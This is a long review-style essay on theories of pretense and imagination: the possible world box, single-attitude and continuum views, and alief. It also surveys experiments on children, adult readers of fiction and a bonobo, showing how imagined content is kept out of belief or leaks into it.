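Nichols and Stich regard Leslie's quotation marks and their possible world box as two notations for the same idea, but they disagree with him about whether the pretend content must be embedded in a larger representation. Leslie embeds it in an M-representation, with "I PRETEND" in front of it. For Nichols and Stich, the child at the tea party only needs "this cup contains tea" in the possible world box. An older child who says "I'm pretending there's tea in it" also has a representation about pretending in the belief box, but the game doesn't require it.

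Stich and Tarzia compare this with thirst. A thirsty person has "I drink some water" in the desire box, which is enough to make them reach for the glass. If they say "I want some water", they also have a belief about their desire. Stich and Tarzia also describe a New Caledonian crow that bent a piece of wire to pull food out of a narrow pipe. This behavior gives us no reason to think that the crow had the concept of wanting.

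Nichols and Stich also ask which box Leslie's representation belongs in. If "I pretend that the banana is a telephone" is in the belief box, it can't explain why the child picks up the banana, because beliefs alone don't motivate action. If it is in the desire box, it gives the child a goal, but the child would still need to know what people do when they pretend that something is a telephone. The obvious answer is that they behave roughly as they would with a real one. Leslie's theory would then need a desire to behave that way, which Nichols and Stich had already proposed.

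Others had also doubted that copying a representation produces a thought about a representation. In *Pretend Play*, Jarrold, Carruthers and colleagues compare copying to painting a portrait from a photograph, which produces a picture of the person, not of the photograph. Likewise, a copied thought about a banana is still about the banana. They accept that a child who refuses to eat a mud pie knows, in a sense, that she is pretending, but this may only mean that she keeps pretending separate from her other attitudes and acts accordingly.

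The evidence from autism does little to settle whether pretenders use the concept PRETEND. If a single mechanism puts content into the possible world box and also helps people reason about minds, damage to it would impair both abilities either way. Devitt (2006), in *Some Problems with a Behavioristic account of Early Group Pretense*, replies that the damage seems more specific. Autistic children do well on a version of the false-belief test that uses photographs instead of beliefs, which still requires them to keep track of content that conflicts with reality. This is a problem for the idea that the box itself is damaged in autism, unless people can reason about an outdated photograph without using the box.

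### Is pretending "behaving as if"?

To join a game that someone else starts, a child has to make some sense of what the other person is doing. Nichols and Stich proposed that a child who sees her mother talk into a banana understands her as "behaving in a way that would be appropriate if" the banana were a telephone, and that the child doesn't need to think about her mother's mind to do so.

Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, argue that this description fits far too many actions. It fits a mother who mistakes an apple-shaped candle for an apple and tries to bite it, so a daughter who relied on it would conclude that her mother is pretending. It also fits actions that involve no mistake. A mother who draws with charcoal is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the charcoal were a crayon. Almost any action resembles some other action in this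 way, yet there is no sign that children see pretense everywhere.

The description also leaves out obvious cases. A girl pushes a pencil across a table and says "vroom". If the pencil were a car, it would not be appropriate for her to push it by hand or make engine noises. She would get in and look out of the window. In a similar example from Devitt, a child pretends that a teddy bear can talk. If the bear could talk, the child would be quiet and listen, but the pretending child talks for it.

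People who pretend in front of children also tend to smile, exaggerate their movements and stop before an action is complete. Friedman and Leslie point out that these cues make matters worse for the theory, even though they distinguish a game from a mistake. A mother who winks and waves a stone above the paper without touching it behaves less like someone drawing with a crayon than she would without the wink.

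One of Friedman and Leslie's objections comes from Leslie's earlier worry about what toddlers learn by watching others pretend. When a child sees her mother pretend that a banana is a telephone, the possible world box keeps the child from concluding that the banana is a telephone, but not from concluding that people should treat bananas as telephones. Friedman and Leslie think that she avoids the second mistake because she represents her mother as pretending.

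Stich and Tarzia concede nearly all of this and call the original account of recognition clearly inadequate. They instead describe pretending as a kind of game. Imagine a room with a large television, where players choose a video clip and imitate it with whatever objects they find. If the clip shows a fire engine, a player can run across the room wailing like a siren, or push a toy truck while making the noise. The imitation only has to resemble the clip in ways that stand out. In pretense, the possible world box replaces the television, and the player tries to imitate the events it describes in the same way.

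This explains the pencil example. The girl's premise is that a noisy car is going by, and the moving pencil and the "vroom" reproduce the most noticeable parts of that event. She doesn't have to behave as she would around a car. The candle and charcoal examples also fit, because manner cues now have the separate role of signalling that someone is playing, and a mother who bites a candle by mistake gives no such signal. When Daddy says in an odd, loud voice that he is very sleepy and gives an enormous yawn, the child realises that a game has begun. She tries out "Daddy is very sleepy" as a premise in her own possible world box, and notices that he is doing something like what the Daddy in the box would do. The exaggeration makes the yawn less realistic but easier to notice.

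The same signal could stop a child from learning the wrong lesson about bananas, although Stich and Tarzia don't discuss that objection. But the child would have to recognise a special kind of activity in which ordinary lessons don't apply. Friedman and Leslie had warned that adding an idea such as "non-serious" to a behavioural theory may turn out to be adding PRETEND under another name. Stich and Tarzia can accept that the child has a concept of pretending, as long as it is the concept of a game and not of a mental state. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it was in 2000, and it matters less for quarantine because both sides agree that the child separates the content of the game from belief.

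Stich and Tarzia also argue that Leslie faces the same demand for an explanation. A mother who wants to pretend that a banana is a telephone could hold it to her ear, point it and say "bang", or slide it along the table and say "zoom". Friedman and Leslie write that the thought I PRETEND THIS BANANA "IT IS A TELEPHONE" serves partly as a command to the system that plans actions, but they don't explain how that system selects holding the banana to her ear. Stich and Tarzia call it "concept magic" to suppose that having a concept explains a complicated ability. The criticism is fair, but it shows that Leslie's account is unfinished, not that it is wrong, and Stich and Tarzia accept that his supporters could adopt the answer Stich and Tarzia give.

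### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory's largest gap is that it doesn't explain how the UpDater works. When a child pretends that a banana is a telephone, the belief that it will go brown by Friday should presumably drop out of the game. The belief that it is on the kitchen table should stay, and it is hard to say whether the belief that it is yellow should. Nobody knows how people sort their beliefs like this, quickly and mostly without noticing, when a new fact arrives. This is a version of what cognitive scientists call the frame problem, and Nichols and Stich say that they have no idea how the process works. They argue that people update their beliefs successfully every day, so some mechanism must exist, and it needs to do nothing more for pretense than it already does in ordinary life. That is a good reason to think that there is an UpDater, but until someone describes how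 it works, the theory can't predict which real facts players will carry into a game.

The link from the box to action is also in doubt. Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, recalls two comic improvisers who were supposed to be fighting a duel and suddenly pretended to mount pterodactyls and joust. If conditional beliefs guide pretense, each of them must have believed something like "if I were in a duel, I would mount a pterodactyl", and nobody believes that. Someone playing a doctor can also choose whether to operate, but can't simply choose what to believe about how they would act as a doctor. Van Leeuwen concludes that imagination guides pretend actions directly.

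Nichols and Stich allow conditionals about what "might" happen as well as what would, which makes their account of the pterodactyl example a little less absurd. Stich and Tarzia's version handles the example better, because the player only needs to believe that events of a certain sort are going on "there", in the imagined scene, and to want to produce something similar. The improvisers could believe that jousting on pterodactyls is going on there without having any opinion about what they would do in a duel.

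Nichols and Stich don't explain why people want to pretend. They suspect the question is like asking why people want sex, and that the answer lies in evolution rather than a further motive. A more basic question is whether the box is needed. Van Leeuwen observes that if the conditional beliefs were already in place, the pretender would behave the same way even if the possible world box were empty, and Langland-Hassan argues that the box is redundant.

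## Can pretense be explained without a separate store or attitude?

Leslie, Nichols and Stich all assume that a child who pretends an empty cup is full has a mental representation with the content "this cup is full", so they need a mechanism to keep it apart from her beliefs. Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, rejects the assumption. He thinks pretenders need only ordinary desires and ordinary beliefs about what would happen if the pretend premise were true. He calls this the single-attitude theory, because it treats imagining as a way of using beliefs rather than a further attitude.

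### The full cup, using only beliefs

Suppose that an adult smiles broadly and, with exaggerated care, tips an empty toy teapot over an empty cup. On the single-attitude theory, the child's thoughts run roughly as follows:

1. She notices the smile and the odd movements, and concludes that the adult has started a game in which people act as they would at a tea party.
2. She wants to play too.
3. She believes that if the adult had poured tea into the cup, the cup would now be full.
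4. Because she wants to play, she concludes that she should act as if the cup were full.
5. The adult turns the cup over. She knows that liquid falls out of upturned cups, so she concludes that if the cup had been full, it would now be empty.
6. She concludes that she should now act as if the cup were empty, and points to it when the adult asks for the empty one.

Like the conditional beliefs in Nichols and Stich's theory, these beliefs can all be true while the cup is empty. Unlike in their theory, "the cup is full" occurs only inside longer thoughts, so the child has nothing to quarantine.

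Langland-Hassan (2020) argues in *Explaining Imagination* that many games need even less. A five-year-old who pretends to be a lion knows that lions walk on four legs and roar, and she wants to make herself a bit like one. She doesn't have to work out what she would do if she were a lion. Likewise, a child in the banana game wants to treat the banana a bit like a telephone. The tea party requires "if" beliefs only because the players have to work out what has happened to the tea.

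Langland-Hassan's main argument against the possible world box is that the extra representation it requires is either unnecessary or useless. Suppose someone wonders what would happen if a wild boar ran into a lecture. She believes that boars are dangerous, that frightened people scream, and that students photograph anything unusual, so she can infer that there would be screaming and photographs. On Nichols and Stich's account, she first puts "a boar is in the lecture" into the box. But she can use her general beliefs without doing that, and if she lacked them, the box couldn't supply them, because it contains only the premise and copies of what she believes.

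The dilemma shows that the box adds no information, but the box might still help. A sheet of paper adds no information to a long multiplication, but most people need one. Van Leeuwen makes a similar point in *Pennywise Parsimony*, with an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A shepherd comes to believe that if the sheep are out of their pen, they are down by the river. The beliefs he needs to reach this conclusion may not come to mind at once, and keeping in mind the premise that the sheep are out helps him search for those beliefs. During the search, he doesn't believe that the sheep are out, and he hasn't yet formed the "if" belief. Van Leeuwen thinks the shepherd must be supposing that they are out, which is a separate attitude.

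Langland-Hassan would say the shepherd is asking himself a question. People also ask themselves questions about facts, such as who the governor of Ohio is, and nobody calls that imagining. This is a fair reply, but a mind that can hold a question while it looks for the answer already has something like a temporary workspace.

### Elaborations that nobody believes would happen

The improvisers who mounted pterodactyls in the middle of a duel seem to pose a serious problem for a theory that relies on beliefs about what would happen. Langland-Hassan replies that players can add a new premise whenever they like. If they want a tornado to hit the tea party, they ask themselves what would happen if one did, and use their beliefs about tornadoes to answer. They needn't believe that tornadoes often strike tea parties. Players choose the new premise according to what they want from the game, so he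 doesn't need a Script Elaborator to choose it.

The single-attitude theory handles outlandish elaborations about as well as the possible world box does, and with fewer parts. Neither theory explains why a player thinks of a pterodactyl rather than a horse. The single-attitude theory has the further difficulty of explaining what state the player is in when the idea first occurs to them.

Chasid's *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* concentrates on ideas that arrive unbidden, such as the idea that the dice on the table are chatting to each other. A belief is correct or incorrect, rests on some reason or evidence, and causes tension when it clashes with other beliefs, and the believer can usually report it. Someone who finds himself imagining that dice are chatting isn't making a mistake, has no evidence for it, and feels no need to check his beliefs. He can report that he imagined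 it, but not that he judged it to be true.

Langland-Hassan could answer that the person judges only that chatting dice are possible. Van Leeuwen objects to translating imaginings into judgments about what is possible. If he imagines a unicorn in his garden and it turns out that unicorns are impossible, the judgment that they are possible would be false, but he would have done nothing wrong by imagining one.

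These objections are more convincing for daydreams than for games. Players in a shared game can be wrong about pretend content. A child who points to the upright cup when asked for the empty one has made a mistake, as we should expect if she has beliefs about the game. Once an improviser pretends to mount a pterodactyl and a partner goes along with it, both can correctly believe that their game now includes pterodactyls. The single-attitude theory can therefore explain outlandish pretense after the players have adopted an idea. It explains less convincingly how someone considers the idea before then.

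Van Leeuwen also doubts that the theory simplifies much, because a mind that has beliefs can already represent things, reason from them and act on them. To imagine, it only has to do the same with content it adds at will, act on that content only in settings such as games, and keep the conclusions out of its beliefs. The simplification does seem small. But keeping the conclusions out of its beliefs is quarantine itself, and listing it as an ability doesn't explain how the mind does it.

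### Does imagining guide action directly?

Langland-Hassan, like Nichols and Stich, holds that pretenders act on beliefs. In *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, Van Leeuwen argues that they act on mental images and planned movements. Besides the pterodactyl case, he uses pretense inside pretense to argue against conditional beliefs. In the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, James Dean plays a teenager who pretends to be a married man looking for a house. An adult could likewise pretend to be a child who is pretending to be a dinosaur. Van Leeuwen thinks this adult would need the belief "if I were a child, then if I were a dinosaur, I would hunt", which makes no sense. This objection is weaker than the one about pterodactyls, because most adults know how children play at dinosaurs and could act like that.

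A story about a skunk best illustrates Van Leeuwen's own theory. He was jogging when he saw one ahead. He pictured it spraying, pictured himself crossing the road beyond the reach of the spray, and then ran along that path. To choose the path, he had to place the real skunk and the imaginary spray in the same visual scene. If he had only pretended there was a skunk, his mind would have guided his legs in almost the same way. He pictured the spray because he believed skunks spray, so belief affected the action by affecting what he imagined.

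In pretend play, a player can react to a mental image, such as by ducking an imaginary sword, or imitate one, such as a flying bird in charades. Van Leeuwen thinks that the player then forms beliefs about the images ("that is an imaginary skunk") and that these may prevent an action, but that imagining leads to action without going through beliefs.

He also describes cases that are partly pretense. Two friends at a swimming pool watch children dive and hold up fingers to score the dives. On his account, an image of a diving judge comes to mind and shapes what they do, though neither has decided to play a judge. This case is hard to explain if people always act either on beliefs and desires or on imaginary versions of both, because the friends are neither fully pretending nor simply giving their opinions.

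The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. Imagining a face activates a brain area that also responds to seeing one, which suggests that imagery and perception share machinery. But in 2011 Van Leeuwen knew of no rigorous test of whether images merge with perception during pretend play, which is hard to do properly inside a scanner. *Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to him, accepts that imagery helps to guide pretense but argues that it can only supplement belief-based theories. The skunk story supports the reply. An image can guide where the jogger runs, but he also needs a belief about whether the skunk is real to decide whether to warn the next jogger.

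### Does immersion blur the boundary?

People who become absorbed in a game or a role may stop noticing that they are imagining. Schellenberg (2013), in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, argues that we can explain this only if imagining and believing lie on a continuum. Someone deeply immersed in imagining that she is a talented wizard may start to take it to be true. Her state has then lost some of the typical effects of imagining and gained some of those of belief. Schellenberg compares this to the range of shades between pure yellow and pure red, which are clearly different even though some shades between them are hard to call either. She therefore draws a single box for belief and imagination, but allows that a row of boxes running from one to the other could express the same idea.

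Liao and Doggett (2014) defend the boundary in *The Imagination Box*, but they begin with a case that seems to favour Schellenberg. Jim Carrey hardly ever dropped the role of the comedian Andy Kaufman while filming *Man on the Moon*. A friend said that Carrey had been himself on only two of the 85 days, and that he later sometimes woke up as one of Kaufman's alter egos.

Schellenberg's continuum would explain why people can slip into immersion without noticing. Liao and Doggett reply that the content changes as well as the attitude. A mother dragged into a game of cops and robbers begins by believing "I am a mother pretending to be a cop". Once she is immersed, she imagines "I am a cop". She never believes she is a cop, so a gradual shift from belief to imagination would not take her from the first thought to the second.

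Liao and Doggett also point out that immersed people keep track of reality. While immersed in playing Kaufman, Carrey still played to the cameras, though Kaufman was not making a film. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, an adult at a pretend picnic with a three- or four-year-old bit into a Playdough biscuit. This shocked the children, who would have had less reason for surprise if they had half believed it was food. Liao and Doggett suggest that immersion has to do with where people direct their attention. Carrey was concentrating on being Kaufman, but he still knew he was acting.

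The Playdough result is good evidence that an absorbed child keeps her ordinary beliefs, but weaker evidence that none of her mental states is partly belief-like. Schellenberg also thinks that a child immersed in being a crocodile still believes, in the background, that her "jaws" are arms. The better objection is that a few borderline cases don't justify redrawing the whole diagram. Liao and Doggett note that some emotions also resemble beliefs, and merging two boxes for every such case would leave one large box that explained nothing.

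### Do readers treat fiction differently from fact?

In *Fiction and Narrative*, Derek Matravers thinks that readers follow a novel and a history in the same way, by building a mental model of the people and events described. Reading Thomas de Quincey's "The Revolt of the Tartars", for example, is on his view the same experience whether the reader takes it to be fiction or non-fiction. Many philosophers think that fiction invites readers to imagine and non-fiction invites them to believe, but Matravers rejects this as an account of what happens in a reader's mind.

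Even if readers build the same kind of mental model from fiction and non-fiction, they must still decide which parts of it to believe. In *Non-Fictions and Narrative Truths*, Matravers distinguishes the features narratives have because they are narratives from those that help form readers' beliefs about the world. So his view still requires quarantine, but at a different stage. Nichols and Stich could accept much of this, since they hold that the same inference mechanism works on both pretend content and beliefs.

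In *Imagining Stories*, Van Leeuwen argues that readers of fiction need two states: believing that something is true in the story and imagining it. Readers of *The Lord of the Rings* may believe that Gandalf smokes a pipe in the story. They may also picture him picking a flower on his way into the Shire, without thinking that this is part of the story. But people can also imagine extra details when reading a history book, so although the example shows that readers imagine things, it doesn't show that they do so only with fiction.

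### What each view predicts about leakage

These philosophers were mostly trying to explain play and reading, not leakage, so the predictions below are inferences from their theories.

| View | What keeps pretend content apart | How it could leak into belief |
|---|---|---|
| One store with conditional content | A qualifier, such as "if he had poured tea" or "in our game" | The qualifier drops off and leaves an ordinary false belief |
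| Two stores | A different causal role | A conclusion reached in the pretense ends up among the beliefs |
| A continuum | Distance from the belief end, which immersion reduces | The imagining gradually becomes more like a belief |

Van Leeuwen, like Nichols and Stich, would expect pretend content to leak into feeling. He thinks images arouse emotion by the same routes as perception. He would also expect small leaks into movement, as with the friends at the pool, even when no belief has changed. Leaks into feeling are harder to explain on the single-attitude theory, since it isn't obvious why a child who believes only that a monster would be frightening should feel frightened now. If Matravers is right, whether a narrative leaks into belief should depend less on how readers follow it than on how they later decide what to accept. A reader who never decides could pick up false claims from a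 novel as easily as from an unreliable history.

False beliefs that appear long after a game or story would not settle whether there is one store or two. On the single-attitude theory, they could arise when a belief loses the words "in our game". But Nichols and Stich think an older child remembers the tea party through a belief about what the players pretended, and that belief could lose its qualifier in the same way.

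The continuum makes a more distinctive prediction, that pretend content should leak further into belief as players become more immersed, while the game is still going on. Interrupting the game with a sudden question about the real cup would help to test this. If immersed players have only turned their attention away from reality, they should answer correctly at once. If they have come to partly believe that the cup is full, they should hesitate or make mistakes, and more so the more immersed they were.

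## How well do people and other animals keep pretend content out of their beliefs?

Tamar Szabó Gendler drew the contrast between quarantining and contagion in a 2003 paper, *On the Relation between Pretense and Belief*. She noticed two regularities in make-believe, quarantining and what she called mirroring. Mirroring means that whatever the players haven't settled follows as it would in the real world. At Leslie's tea party, for example, the cup that nobody tipped over stays "full".

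Both regularities have exceptions. Pretend content can differ from anything a person could believe, which Gendler called disparity. For example, there may be no answer to how much pretend tea landed on the table, and players can find the pretend end of the human race funny. The exception to quarantining is contagion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two kinds. In affective transmission, a feeling carries over, as with the person who hesitates at the closet. In cognitive transmission, imagining something makes it come to mind more easily, so a person who has been imagining sheep may mistake a rock for a ram. That person briefly has a false belief about the rock but doesn't believe that the imagined sheep were real.

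In *Imaginative contagion* (2006), Gendler suggests that contagion is more common than people had recognised. Her examples come from visual imagery, imagined movement, emotional responses to fiction and social priming, where briefly thinking about a group of people is supposed to change behaviour. The priming examples are now weak support, because other laboratories repeated several well-known priming experiments and did not get the same results.

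### Fear without belief

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. In 2007, a reporter there saw a visitor gripping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. She presumably believed that the glass would hold, since she had stepped onto it. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) says that such a visitor also has an "alief", whose content is roughly "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

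An alief links a representation of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act. Seeing the thing, or merely thinking about it, tends to activate all three together, and the alief can conflict with what the person believes. Gendler takes many of her examples from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one of his experiments, participants were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they had just eaten some of the same fudge and knew that only the shape was different.

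Another of Rozin's experiments helps distinguish alief from imagination. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle, even though nobody had asked them to imagine that it contained cyanide. Gendler concludes that a person can have an alief without accepting its content even in imagination. People also can't choose their aliefs the way they can, more or less, choose what to imagine.

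In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Doggett doubts that alief is a single state. Everyone can agree that a representation produces a feeling and a readiness to act, but he asks whether an alief is anything more than those three things happening together, and whether their supposed unity explains anything. These are fair questions, but the examples still show that people can hesitate or recoil without believing that anything is wrong.

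Gendler judges what someone believes by what they say when asked directly, how they would bet, what they infer and how they behave overall. By these measures, a man who shrieks when a slime monster in a film heads for the camera, but stays in his seat, doesn't believe that he is in danger. His shriek also doesn't show that the mechanism for pretense has failed, because people who aren't pretending anything react in similar ways to glass floors and to fudge shaped like dog feces.

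### Children and the monster in the box

Henry Wellman and David Estes reported in 1986 that even three-year-olds know the difference between a thought and a thing. For example, they told the children about one boy who had a cookie and another who was only thinking about one, and asked which cookie someone could see, touch or eat. Most answered correctly.

Paul Harris and colleagues suspected that cookies were too dull to be a fair test. In *Monsters, ghosts and witches* (1991), they showed four- and six-year-olds that a large box was empty, then asked some to pretend that it contained a rabbit and others a monster. The experimenter then made an excuse to leave the room. Some of the younger children who had imagined a monster didn't want her to go. Many of those left alone touched the box or looked inside, and afterwards many said they had wondered whether there was a creature in it after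 all.

Harris and his colleagues explained this by availability. Once children have pictured a monster in the box, the possibility comes easily to mind and so seems more likely. If so, pretend content had slightly affected the children's beliefs, since they had begun to doubt something they had just seen. But an alief could explain the fear, and curiosity could explain looking into the box. The children may also have still been playing.

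In *Individual and developmental differences in children's understanding of the fantasy-reality distinction*, Bourchier and Davis (2000) tested the availability explanation with four- to seven-year-olds. They compared what the children did when asked to pretend, or to do a task without pretense, with what they did unprompted and how they justified it. The first experiment suggested that some children, and some ages, were more prone to confusion than others. In the second experiment, the researchers also watched the children alone in the room before the task began. The age differences disappeared, and so did the relationship between prompted and unprompted behaviour. Bourchier and Davis suggested that children's motives for the unprompted behaviour may depend on what has just happened, so a child's going to the box is poor evidence of what the child believes is inside it.

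Children do much better at keeping one pretense apart from another. According to Liao and Gendler, by the age of four they can follow two players who use the same pebbles differently, and they know that one is pretending to bake an apple cake and the other a plum cake. Deena Skolnick and Paul Bloom tested whether children also keep fictional worlds apart. They asked 24 adults and 24 children aged four to six about familiar characters, according to Scientific American. The children typically said that Batman isn't real, that Batman thinks Robin is real, and that Batman doesn't think Nemo, the cartoon fish, is real. The adults mostly agreed. In a second study, children said that characters from the same world could act on each other. In the British Psychological Society's example, Batman can touch Robin but not SpongeBob.

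So children don't put everything unreal into one category. This is a small complication for Nichols and Stich, because a single possible world box would need some way of keeping Gotham City apart from the sea floor where SpongeBob lives. Scope tags like those Cosmides and Tooby propose would do this easily. Fictional worlds also aren't completely separate, since one can contain another as fiction. Skolnick and Bloom, quoted in Futility Closet's *Fancy That* (2024), point out that James Bond lives in a world much like ours and so should think that Cinderella is make-believe, while Cinderella should have no opinion about him.

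Young children may even quarantine stories too strictly. Rebekah Richert and Erin Smith (2011), in *Preschoolers' Quarantining of Fantasy Stories*, told children aged three and a half to five and a half stories in which a character solved a problem. The children were less likely to use the solution on a similar real problem if the story was about fantasy characters than if it was about real people, even though the solution would have worked in both cases.

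### What adults learn from stories

Adult readers rarely finish a novel believing its characters are real, but they find it harder to keep its background information out of their beliefs. In a 1997 study, Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis put false statements into a piece of fiction, such as that sunlight is good for your skin. Liao and Gendler report that people who read these statements in the story were more inclined to believe them about the real world. The story was set either at the readers' own university or at another one, and it influenced readers more when they didn't know the setting. Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the experiment two years later. They also found that stories changed beliefs, but they did not find that a familiar setting protected readers.

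Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues tested knowledge instead of agreement. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), participants read short stories that got some facts right and others wrong, then took a general knowledge test. After reading an error, they were more likely to give it as an answer, even when the correct answer was fairly well known. They also tended to think they had known the wrong answer before reading the story.

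These readers knew they were reading fiction, but they had to guess which parts the author had made up. It is usually sensible to assume that a realistic novel is right about capital cities, and reasonable to learn from one that Lisbon is on the Tagus. But when the author gets a fact wrong, by mistake or on purpose, the same habit produces a false belief. This is still leakage, but it happens because the reader has misjudged where the pretense ends. Liao and Gendler note that nobody would start to believe in dragons after reading a fantasy, and that experimenters had mostly used realistic stories.

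Telling people that a text is fiction doesn't seem to help much. In one experiment that Liao and Gendler describe, a narrative changed beliefs as much when the researchers labelled it a script for a television drama as when they labelled it a news transcript. (Researchers have since asked whether language models also learn claims that their training texts label as fiction.)

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) warned participants that the stories might contain errors, but participants relied on the stories just as much. Giving them easier stories, which should have left more attention for checking, didn't help either. Participants learned fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still learned some. Other researchers had more encouraging results. L. J. Shrum and colleagues found that television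 had less influence on people's estimates of how common crime is when they were first prompted to think about television as a possible influence. Cornelia Pechmann and Chuan-Fong Shih found that films with attractive smokers made young people more inclined to smoke, unless an anti-smoking message came first.

The successful warnings were about one subject, whereas Marsh and Fazio's readers had to watch for errors on any subject. With a general warning, a reader doesn't know which sentence to doubt. The key-pressing result also suggests that readers can check a story as they go but usually don't.

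Absorption in a story may also affect what people believe afterwards. Green asked people to read about a gay man who encounters homophobia at a reunion of his old fraternity. Readers who reported being more "transported", or caught up in the story, agreed more strongly afterwards that people in fraternities are homophobic, even after Green allowed for their earlier attitudes and experience. Supporters of a continuum between imagining and believing would expect this. But Green didn't instruct readers to become more or less absorbed, and people who find a story believable may be more absorbed for that reason.

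A story's effect on beliefs can also grow over time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs straight after reading, and a larger one on a group tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs immediately after the story, but certainty had returned to normal after two weeks.

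Readers may remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story. This is compatible with both scope tags and the single-attitude theory, so the delay isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert offered a more general explanation of why stories affect beliefs. He contrasted Descartes' view, that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it, with Spinoza's view, that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and need further time and effort to reject it. If Spinoza was right, people would believe pretend content first and quarantine it afterwards, and anyone too tired or distracted to do so would be left with a false belief.

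In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone asked people to learn the meanings of unfamiliar words from statements such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials, a tone sounded just afterwards and participants had to press a button. This interruption led them to later remember false statements as true more often, but not true statements as false. If the interruption had simply made people forget what the screen had shown, both kinds of mistake should have become more common.

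A second set of experiments, *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), used crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Participants knew what red meant, but some had to search for digits while they read. These distracted participants recommended prison sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound less serious. The false statements made little difference for participants who read without distraction.

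The Brains Blog's *Imagination and delusion* cites a related result from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. He told people that the feedback they would get on a task was fixed beforehand and had nothing to do with how well they did. They still formed beliefs about their performance that matched the feedback. So a warning may not undo the effect of a claim, although people could have considered the feedback neutrally at first and been swayed by it later.

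Later experiments found that Gilbert's result depends on the statements used. In *Believe It or Not*, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) pointed out that learning that a monishna is not a star tells a person almost nothing, so there is little to remember except the original sentence. But learning that the statement "this man owns a television" is false gives a fairly clear picture of a man without one. When learning that a statement was false was informative in this way, interruptions no longer made people remember false statements as true.

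In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) found that interrupting participants did not stop them from rejecting false statements that conflicted with solid background knowledge. People seemed to check such statements quickly and with little effort as they read.

Gilbert's theory is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover all understanding. It may still describe what happens when people have nothing to check a statement against and little reason to remember that it was false. Pretend play is usually different, because a child at a pretend tea party can see that the cup is empty. We should expect the tea party to leave the child's beliefs unchanged, and a novel about an unfamiliar country to have more influence on what its readers believe.

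Marsh's readers are harder to explain, since they learned errors about facts that many of them could have known. But people who can reject a false claim quickly may not bother to do so while reading a story. Participants in the statement experiments knew they would be asked about truth, while Marsh's readers were following a plot. People seem to keep pretend content out of their beliefs without extra effort when it conflicts with something obvious, but to need some deliberate checking when it doesn't.

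### Telling an image from a sight

A pretender who pictures tea in the cup can also mistake the image for something seen. Vision and visual imagery use many of the same brain areas. In 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana on a screen while she secretly projected a faint picture of the object there. They made the opposite mistake, describing the picture as their own imagining, and some were surprised that their banana was upright.

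Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, considered two ways the brain could avoid mistaking imagination for reality. It could keep track of the intention to imagine and discount the resulting images. Or it could treat anything strong enough as real, since imagined images are usually weaker than what we see. They asked people to imagine a pattern of slanted lines while watching flickering visual noise. At the end, a real pattern faintly appeared for some participants, and the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen one. They asked each person only once, because people would start looking for real patterns after the first question.

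People were more likely to report seeing a pattern when they were imagining that same pattern, even if the screen showed only noise. If the brain discounted what it had deliberately imagined, they should have been less likely to report one. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain adds the imagined and perceived signals together, and judges the pattern to be real if the total passes a "reality threshold". On this account, people could not tell a sufficiently vivid mental image from something they saw.

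In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra, Fleming and two colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people doing a similar task. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps process what people see, was stronger when they judged a pattern to be real, even if they had only imagined it. Activity in the anterior insula, a region further forward, varied with their yes-or-no judgement.

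These results don't favour a mechanism that labels images as imaginary from the start, at least for simple patterns in noise. They are weaker evidence about pretend content in general. Someone who pretends that a banana is a telephone doesn't need a vivid picture of a telephone, and could check one by touch or against what they know about the room. The threshold concerns whether something seems to be in view, and a person can still doubt that it is really there, as people do with mirages.

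### Pretend juice for a bonobo

Until 2026, the evidence for pretense in other apes was almost entirely anecdotal. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes Viki, a chimpanzee raised by humans, who at 18 months pulled an imaginary toy along by an imaginary rope and pretended it had caught on the furniture. Such stories are hard to interpret because an ape might only be repeating movements that people had rewarded or enjoyed.

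In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) adapted the toddlers' tea party to test Kanzi. He was 43 and had grown up among people, who taught him to communicate with more than 300 symbols. He also responded to spoken questions. He first learned to point to the container that held real juice, and got all 18 trials right.

On the pretend trials, the experimenter "poured" from an empty pitcher into two transparent, empty cups, "emptied" one cup back into the pitcher, and asked where the juice was. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects* (2026) reports that on 34 of 50 trials, Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have been full. Guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a hundred tries. With pretend grapes in two jars, he chose correctly on 31 of 45 trials.

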